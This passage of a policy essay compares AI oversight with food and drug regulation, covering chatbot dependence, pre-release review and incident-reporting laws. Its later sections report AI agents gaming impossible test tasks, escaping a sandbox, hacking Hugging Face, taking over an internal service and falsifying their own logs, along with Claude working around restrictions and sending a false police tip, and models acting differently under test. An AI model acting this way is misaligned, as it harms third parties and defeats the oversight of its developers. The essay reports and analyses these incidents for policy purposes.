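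The complaint about notice is reasonable. The FDA gave food companies three years to replace trans fats, and losing a chatbot can be harder on a person than changing a recipe is on a company. The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users might grieve as they would for a friend. She also thought a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated people practice social skills.

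Users also claimed that the newer models lacked empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this by scoring 2,100 replies from three OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, and found no statistically significant difference in empathy. But the newer models it tested were o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, while most users had moved to GPT-5.2. The 14 scenarios also can't reproduce a relationship that someone has built over months.

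In April 2025, user complaints revealed the fault in the update, but user feedback is a less reliable warning when people are attached to a chatbot. If a chatbot makes people dependent on it, the users most affected may defend it rather than complain.

### Companionship and loneliness

Surveys can measure how many people use AI for company, but not how it affects them. In November 2026, Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital reported on a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. The researchers cautioned that loneliness might lead people to AI, AI might affect their social lives, or something else might explain both.

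Experiments can separate these explanations. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random, between May and July 2026. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile for loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial, but there was no significant effect on their emotional state. Some participants had asked friends or relatives for help that they would normally have sought from ChatGPT.

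The trial has weaknesses that the Southampton study of food dyes did not have. Participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may have affected their answers. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the trial provides little evidence about people who treat it as a companion.

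Research on AI companions is divided. Zhao and colleagues cite a paper by De Freitas and colleagues (2026) titled *AI companions reduce loneliness*, and another by Zhang and colleagues (2026) that links sustained companionship with AI to lower well-being.

### The trial that OpenAI could run

A trial of 625 people can detect a small average change in loneliness, but not a change in psychosis. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07% a week, fewer than one participant would be expected to show signs of it. For a rare outcome, the number of people needed in each of two groups is roughly

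*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates in the two groups, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. Suppose that an update raised the weekly rate by half, from 0.07% to 0.105%. Across 800 million users, that would mean 280,000 more people a week showing signs of psychosis or mania. Detecting it would take 112,000 people in each group.

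Few outside researchers could afford a trial of 224,000 people, but that is less than 0.03% of OpenAI's weekly users. The company already gives new versions to some users before others. It could use these staged releases as safety trials if it chose the early group at random, kept the two groups separate for a few months, and counted signs of distress as well as thumbs-ups.

These trials would compare one version of ChatGPT with another, so they couldn't show how either compares with using no chatbot. A warmer model might also encourage people to reveal more, which would make signs of distress more common in the logs even if nobody felt worse. Researchers would have to follow up with some of the users to check.

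Outsiders can't do this work without the company's data. Zhao and colleagues had to ask participants to share their usage records, and only 326 agreed for the follow-up. OpenAI has been more open than DuPont was about PFOA, since it published its estimates while the lawsuits were under way. But OpenAI cautions that later figures may not be comparable, because its definitions and methods will change. If it reported 0.05% next year, readers could not tell whether fewer users were in distress or the company was counting differently. It could fix this by still publishing a figure under the old definitions alongside any new one, and by letting independent clinicians check a sample of the conversations with users' identities removed.

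## Claude Mythos Preview and US government review before release

OpenAI sent its flattering update to every ChatGPT user within two days, but in April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* reports that Anthropic did so because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could use the model to secure their own software.

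This ability helps attackers as well as defenders. A company that learns of a flaw in its web browser can fix it, but a criminal can use the same flaw to break into people's computers. The restriction gave defenders time to look for flaws first. The hazard stayed the same because the model was as capable as before, but the risk fell because most people who might misuse the model couldn't get it.

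### How large was the jump?

AI companies benefit when people think their models are powerful, so outside assessments of Mythos Preview matter. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but it was unclear whether the model was much better at finding them in practice.

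Attackers need to find a mistake in the code and then exploit it by building an attack that works. Defenders mainly need to find the mistakes, although a working attack can show them which ones to fix first. Epoch AI's review therefore supports Anthropic's decision to restrict the model more strongly than it supports the idea that the model would make software much safer.

Seven months is also a short head start. On the earlier trend, models would have reached the same level by about November 2026, and other developers caught up quickly. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended test network run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy" (December 2026), the institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest network in every completed run, though with their safeguards off and nobody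 actively defending the network.

Defenders have found it hard to use the time. Infosecurity Magazine's "Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes" (November 2026) describes a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4%. Someone still has to check each report, write a fix and get users to install it.

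### General release two months later

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. It announced in "Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5" (June 2026) that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model. Most people could then use the stronger model for ordinary work, but without its full abilities for every request.

This was a staged release, but the first stage was a poor test of the second. The organizations in Project Glasswing were trying to secure software, so their experience couldn't show what criminals would attempt or how the model would affect people who confide in a chatbot for months. Anthropic also decided itself who got early access and when to widen it. By contrast, the EU's REACH law sets the amounts of a chemical at which a company must provide more data.

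Staged release also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. If a company publishes a model's parameters for download (open weights), anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the company can't withdraw it. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for these models, as it is for chemicals that persist in the environment.

### From "an FDA drug" to a voluntary review

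Mythos Preview changed the US government's position. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI and trying to override state safety laws, but they began planning for the government to review new models after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

The government already had a body that could do this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that by May 6 CAISI had announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is useful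 experience, but the count doesn't show how thorough the tests were or whether any company changed a model because of them.

On the same day, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was considering an executive order on models that could create security vulnerabilities. He said companies would release them "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". A drug company carries the burden of proof and can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. If the government had applied Hassett's comparison literally, an AI company would have had to prove its model was safe and get government approval before releasing it.

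The order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker. It invited companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. According to Michigan Public, an earlier version allowed up to 90 days, but the White House called off a signing planned for May because of concerns about innovation and competition from China. The final text rules out using the testing provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

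The closest parallel in food regulation is the FDA's system of voluntary notices for GRAS ingredients, since in both cases a company may go ahead even if officials object. The AI review is stronger in one respect, because government staff can test the model themselves, while the FDA mostly reads evidence that the company has selected.

Thirty days may be enough for testers to find out whether a model can break into a computer network, but it is too short to learn whether people become dependent on a chatbot, which may take months. The order was mainly about cybersecurity. It directed agencies to develop tests of models' hacking abilities and set up a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities.

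### The unpublished framework

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework for the reviews was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House previewed it to a selected group of technology companies, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out.

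In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the effort. They complained that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies while everyone else has to guess at the rules.

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If a company knows the exact test questions, it can train its model to pass them, and a description of a dangerous ability might help someone misuse it. But the government could publish which models the procedure covers, what kinds of risk CAISI examines, and what happens when a model does badly, without publishing the tests themselves. The European Food Safety Authority publishes the list of studies it wants for a new additive, and small companies can read it as easily as large ones.

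Secrecy also makes favoritism harder to detect. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman she was concerned that evaluations would become "another political tool". If the standard is secret, a company that gets a bad result can't easily show that officials treated it unfairly, and the public can't tell whether officials were lenient with a favored company.

### The September accord and the auditors

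On September 29 six companies signed an accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed to CAISI evaluations in May, is not among them. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates only in December, at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the White House published on December 3:

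| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

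These dates make it easier to notice a broken promise. But a company can meet the second commitment by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is only to "aim" for a meeting. The most important step has no closing date, whereas the FDA did set one for Red No. 3, though it kept postponing it.

An AI company that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as a food company that pays the experts on its GRAS panel. In a September 16 letter to the Senate, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups argued that audits must be mandatory and independent.

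### How voluntary is the review?

Companies can legally refuse government review before release. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, notes in its *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026) that no federal law requires anyone to evaluate a model's risks before release.

In practice they may have less choice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills before Congress. They think one of the bills, which would ban the release of an advanced model without approval, would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The practice they describe goes well beyond the wording of the June order.

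A company has reasons to cooperate even if the law doesn't require it to. The federal government is a large customer and can harm a company in other ways. The administration labeled Anthropic a national security threat after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Although that dispute was not about testing before release, other developers could reasonably conclude that refusing a government request is risky.

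Informal pressure can work faster than legislation, as the food companies' pledges on dyes showed, but it is less predictable because it depends on who is in office and how much a company needs the government's goodwill. A developer with no federal contracts may have little to lose by resisting. A law would at least apply the same duties to all developers and give them a clear way to appeal decisions.

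### The bills in Congress

The best-known proposal over the summer was the FRONTIER Act, announced on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill, which grew out of a broader plan, the Great American AI Act. Bullock considered that plan the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

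According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft bill that would make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

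By early December Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to press releases carried by Targeted News Service. All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

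| Bill | Who tests | What blocks a release | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; models must also meet government safety standards | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Lack of approval: a company may not release an advanced model without it | A Democrat |
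| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | The government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | A Democrat; Obernolte has not formally joined |

The MONITOR Act is the closest to Hassett's comparison with drugs, because it keeps a model off the market until someone approves it. A power to block a model is weaker if the model can be released unless the government acts. The EPA had that kind of power over chemicals already on the market and rarely managed to use it.

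The SAFE AI Act goes further than the other two. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Its main weakness is that most duties would begin only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Anthropic went from a restricted preview to general release in about two months. Some delay is unavoidable because the government would have to write the standards and hire the evaluators, but simple duties, such as giving CAISI access to each new model, could start sooner.

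The choice of harms to cover matters as much as the choice of tester. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A major cyberattack could qualify. Harm like that from trans fats would not, however many people fell ill, because each case of heart disease is a separate event. For the same reason, the definition would not cover harm from a chatbot that slightly worsened the mental health of millions of people.

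None of the bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and any bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### Government testers or private ones

Supporters of private testing think the government is too slow to write good rules for AI. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organization that backs the FRONTIER Act. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argued that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants a competitive market of independent verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

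Competition among verifiers could produce better tests, but it could also produce easier ones, because a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one if developers choose who verifies them. Freedman's accountability condition is meant to prevent this, but it is difficult to apply to rare disasters, since a lenient verifier might work for years before a model it passed did serious harm. The government could reduce the problem by assigning verifiers to companies or by paying verifiers from a common fund.

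*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), commenting on another plan for regulating AI, argues that the government might test frontier models faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers. This seems right for now, but if dozens of companies were making such models, a government body would find it harder to keep up, and private testers would become more useful.

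Government evaluators inside a company might also see more than outside testers. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning told Goldman that his group had identified 23 security risks inside the "black box" of frontier models, where only the developers can manage them. An outside tester who can only send questions to a model may miss such problems. But evaluators who work beside the developers for years may become too sympathetic to them, so their results would need checking too.

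### Slow approval and the advantage to large companies

The White House's worry about delay is reasonable, given how often the EPA has missed its deadlines for new chemicals. AI tests are much quicker than animal studies, but CAISI could run short of staff as the EPA did. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it. If five developers each released six models a year, the full $10 million would come to about $330,000 a model for all expenses. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considers CAISI underfunded compared with similar bodies abroad.

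As with industrial chemicals, a staff shortage delays useful products if companies need approval, and lets untested ones through if they don't. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a review requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry it out. More money for CAISI would help in either case and would cost little compared with what the companies spend on the models.

Large companies can also afford reviews more easily than small ones. The usual solution is to regulate only the most capable models, much as REACH requires less data from companies that make small amounts of a chemical. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model would then have no new tests to run. But a small developer that publishes a frontier model with open weights could do as much damage as a large one, so it would be a mistake to exempt companies based on their size.

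Even a fast and well-funded review would miss some problems. Rob van der Veer of the consultancy Software Improvement Group told Goldman that models will remain fragile however much people test them, and that anyone building a system around one should assume it can fail.

A review before release can also come too late, because a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies' models have broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. The SAFE AI Act would address part of this problem by having government evaluators test models before companies use them internally and again before release.

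## The July 2026 break-in by AI agents and the duty to report incidents

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, copies of the models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each copy was working as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. The test environment was supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

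Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They got online through a flaw in a service on OpenAI's network, then entered Hugging Face using flaws in its systems and login details that its users had left exposed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They mainly seemed to want to know how the test's scoring worked. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they accessed five customer datasets.

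The harm came from a test, not from customers using a product. OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype behind most of the attack, so a review before release would not have covered it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale, but the test version lacked the commercial version's safeguards. Unlike testing a food dye on rats, testing a model's ability to hack can harm outsiders if the model escapes.

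### Who noticed, and when

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to a message board; staff advise that the test can continue |
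| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the attack, announces it publicly and says it has told law enforcement |
| July 19 | A new alert reaches OpenAI's security staff |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
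| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the attack. When it announced the attack, it did not know whose model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true but incomplete, because the July 19 alert concerned later actions against OpenAI's own systems, and Hugging Face had already contained the attack by then. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

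OpenAI told Hugging Face within about a day of that alert, but it was much slower to understand the earlier warnings. It had seen agents reach the internet without permission about 55 days before it informed Hugging Face. Its responders knew about a message board in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp its significance in early July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

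### What METR could examine

OpenAI let three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days between July 29 and August 16. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

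OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which left out the warnings in May and the July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also agreed not to examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. METR therefore provides good evidence about the agents' behavior but little about the company's. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that what OpenAI knew and when remains an open question.

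OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Its staff admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings.

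Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. This makes future investigations harder, because detailed logs help investigators only if the agents have not tampered with them.

METR has since asked for deeper access in such cases. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior.

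### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

OpenAI's own timeline supports part of this. By July 5 the company knew that agents could take over a service on its network, and it resumed testing two days later, after making some fixes. An attack on another company was harder to predict, but agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI could have discovered that if it had investigated the May activity properly.

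The complaint also says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The gap is worrying, but it doesn't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other labs have had such incidents, but that doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own.

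Bonta is relying on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The first carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, which could produce a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. Those demands probably matter more to the company than $400,000.

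### What AI laws require before and after release

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Before releasing a frontier model, a company must publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and risk assessments, as the think tank Brookings explains. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They don't need the state's approval to release a model.

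The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, describes one way to comply. Companies that follow it send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, generally by the time they release it.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53, even more closely since the state amended it in 2026, and also sets up an oversight office. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 that will also require companies to report critical safety incidents. The state's emergency management agency will administer the law, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The law also adds audits, according to George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center.

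These are the main duties after something goes wrong:

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, also a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's parameters, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Much the same as in California |
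| Deadline | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, law enforcement or a public safety agency | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
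| What is published | No requirement to publish individual reports | A yearly anonymized summary | A yearly report by the office |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Start | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

California counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also exempts individual incident reports from its public records law, so anyone who wants to know what happened at a particular company still depends on that company, a leak or a lawsuit.

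### The July break-in under these laws

California did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion.

The provision on deception comes closest. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes tests designed to bring out that behavior. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the OpenAI test as excluded, but the exclusion may not apply because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether agents would falsify their own records. It is harder to determine whether the deception showed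 a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgment first, much as DuPont decided whether its findings on PFOA were serious enough to report.

New York's law was not yet in force, but its definition is similar and would probably have led to the same result. The Illinois wording is also similar, so a different result is unlikely there too.

The EU's code was the most likely to require a report. A cyberattack on another company can count as a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on July 20, so the five-day reporting period would have ended on July 25. The argument that a report was required is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, than for the prototype, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. But the prototype did most of the damage. The EU also could not fine AI companies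 under these rules until August 2.

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED, so the incident didn't stay secret despite the lack of a clear duty to report it. KQED also notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. Hugging Face could therefore have had a legal duty to disclose the attack while OpenAI, whose models carried it out, had none.

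A shorter deadline would have changed little, because OpenAI went public the day after it made the connection. Counting the earlier warnings as incidents could have changed more. A 15-day deadline starting on May 26 would have ended on June 10, a month before the attack. Starting on July 5, it would have ended on July 20, a week after the attack, while New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended on July 8. Even an early report would have helped only if an official had read it, understood it and been able to intervene.

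### How well companies can watch AI in use

Companies can report only what they detect. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, also known as NIST AI 800-4, set out the state of monitoring for the US government. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six kinds:

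- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service runs reliably across its servers and other equipment
- human factors: whether people can understand the system and get good results from it
- security: whether it resists attacks and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it benefits people more broadly

A company can monitor operations fairly easily, because a server either responds or it doesn't. Measuring whether a chatbot makes people lonelier is much harder. A system can do well on the first five kinds of monitoring and still cause the kind of slow, widespread harm that trans fats did.

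The main gap in methods is that developers have few validated techniques for monitoring and no agreed terms for comparing results. The difficulties Rao and colleagues list include detecting gradual changes in behavior and identifying deception. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave well in a test but not in ordinary use.

They found that companies share too little about their data, their models' components and their incidents. A developer may see only its model, and a business using that model may see only its own customers. Records from different servers can also be hard to combine. If the same fault appears once at each of 50 businesses, all of them may miss the pattern.

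They also identify companies' incentives and culture, and the cost of monitoring, as barriers. A company that searches harder for incidents will likely find more of them, and may look less safe than a competitor that doesn't search. A low count can therefore mean good safeguards or poor monitoring. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, reduces this problem by covering risks that a company could reasonably be expected to know about.

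These findings are mostly practitioners' views, so they show where monitoring is difficult but not how often it fails. The document also covers only systems that are already deployed, a sensible limit that excludes the July break-in. OpenAI says the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the agents' behavior as unsafe, which would mean it was monitoring its customers' agents more closely than its own.

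### Anthropic and the false police tip

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026), the company said that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

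In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's "After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip..." (October 2026) and a report in The Business Times that month.

The tip seems to have done no harm, though a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person. The tip would not have met California's definition of an incident, since nobody was hurt. Hugging Face could see that someone was attacking its servers, but the police had no obvious way to know that an AI model had sent the tip. Disclosure matters most when the people affected can't discover the cause themselves.

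### Widening the duty to report

OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wants the law to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. That would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not the takeover of OpenAI's internal service that responders discovered on July 5, because the takeover did not involve getting past another company's security. It would also not cover Claude's false tip, which exposed nothing confidential.

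On November 18, California officials recommended going further, with wider incident reporting, independent testing during training and development as well as after release, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). SB 53's narrower reporting duty still applies.

Under a wide reporting duty, officials could receive so many minor reports that they miss the serious ones. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. But 80 incidents at one of the largest developers is manageable. The state could require a report within days when a model enters someone else's system or contacts the public without permission. For escapes that stay inside the company, it could require only a short periodic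 list.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy and urges California to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents. Escapes that cause no injury are valuable evidence because companies can still fix the problem before anyone gets hurt.

The duties in the table also concern reports to governments. They don't require a developer to tell the company whose systems its model has entered, although that company may have the most urgent need to change its passwords.

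## When testing first is worth the delay

The cases so far mostly concern products that reached people too early or stayed in use too long. A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and keep a good product from people who would benefit. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of caution with thalidomide and cyclamate. The United States kept thalidomide, a sedative, off the market and so avoided most of the severe birth defects it caused elsewhere. It also banned the sweetener cyclamate, although there has been little evidence of harm in other countries.

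People rarely notice deaths caused by delays in drug approval, because a patient who dies while a useful drug is under review looks like any other who died of the same disease. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against requiring approval for AI models, calls these deaths the "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA is too cautious because nobody blames it for them. That is plausible for new drugs, but when a harmful food ingredient is already on sale, timid officials leave it on the shelves by doing nothing.

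### Lives lost to slow drug approval

After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed a law in 1962 that made companies prove new drugs were effective as well as safe. According to Econlib, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from an average of 43 a year in the decade before the change to 16 a year in the decade after. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, and the law was meant to keep those out, so the drop doesn't measure how much patients lost.

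Delays to drugs that do work are better evidence. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* (1979) notes that the United States was the 32nd country to approve the cancer drug adriamycin, the 51st to approve rifampin for tuberculosis and the 106th to approve the antibacterial drug co-trimoxazole. According to the essay on AI, the FDA approved the heart drug propranolol three years after it became available in Europe, and didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978.

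*Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which calls for fewer FDA rules, cites a 1985 estimate that delay had caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. Such totals depend on how quickly doctors would have prescribed each drug and how many patients it would have saved, so they are much less certain than the delays themselves.

People still make this complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) points out that the FDA approves about as many new drugs as it did ten years ago, although the number in testing has risen from around 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000. This could be because officials are slow or because the drugs being tested are weaker.

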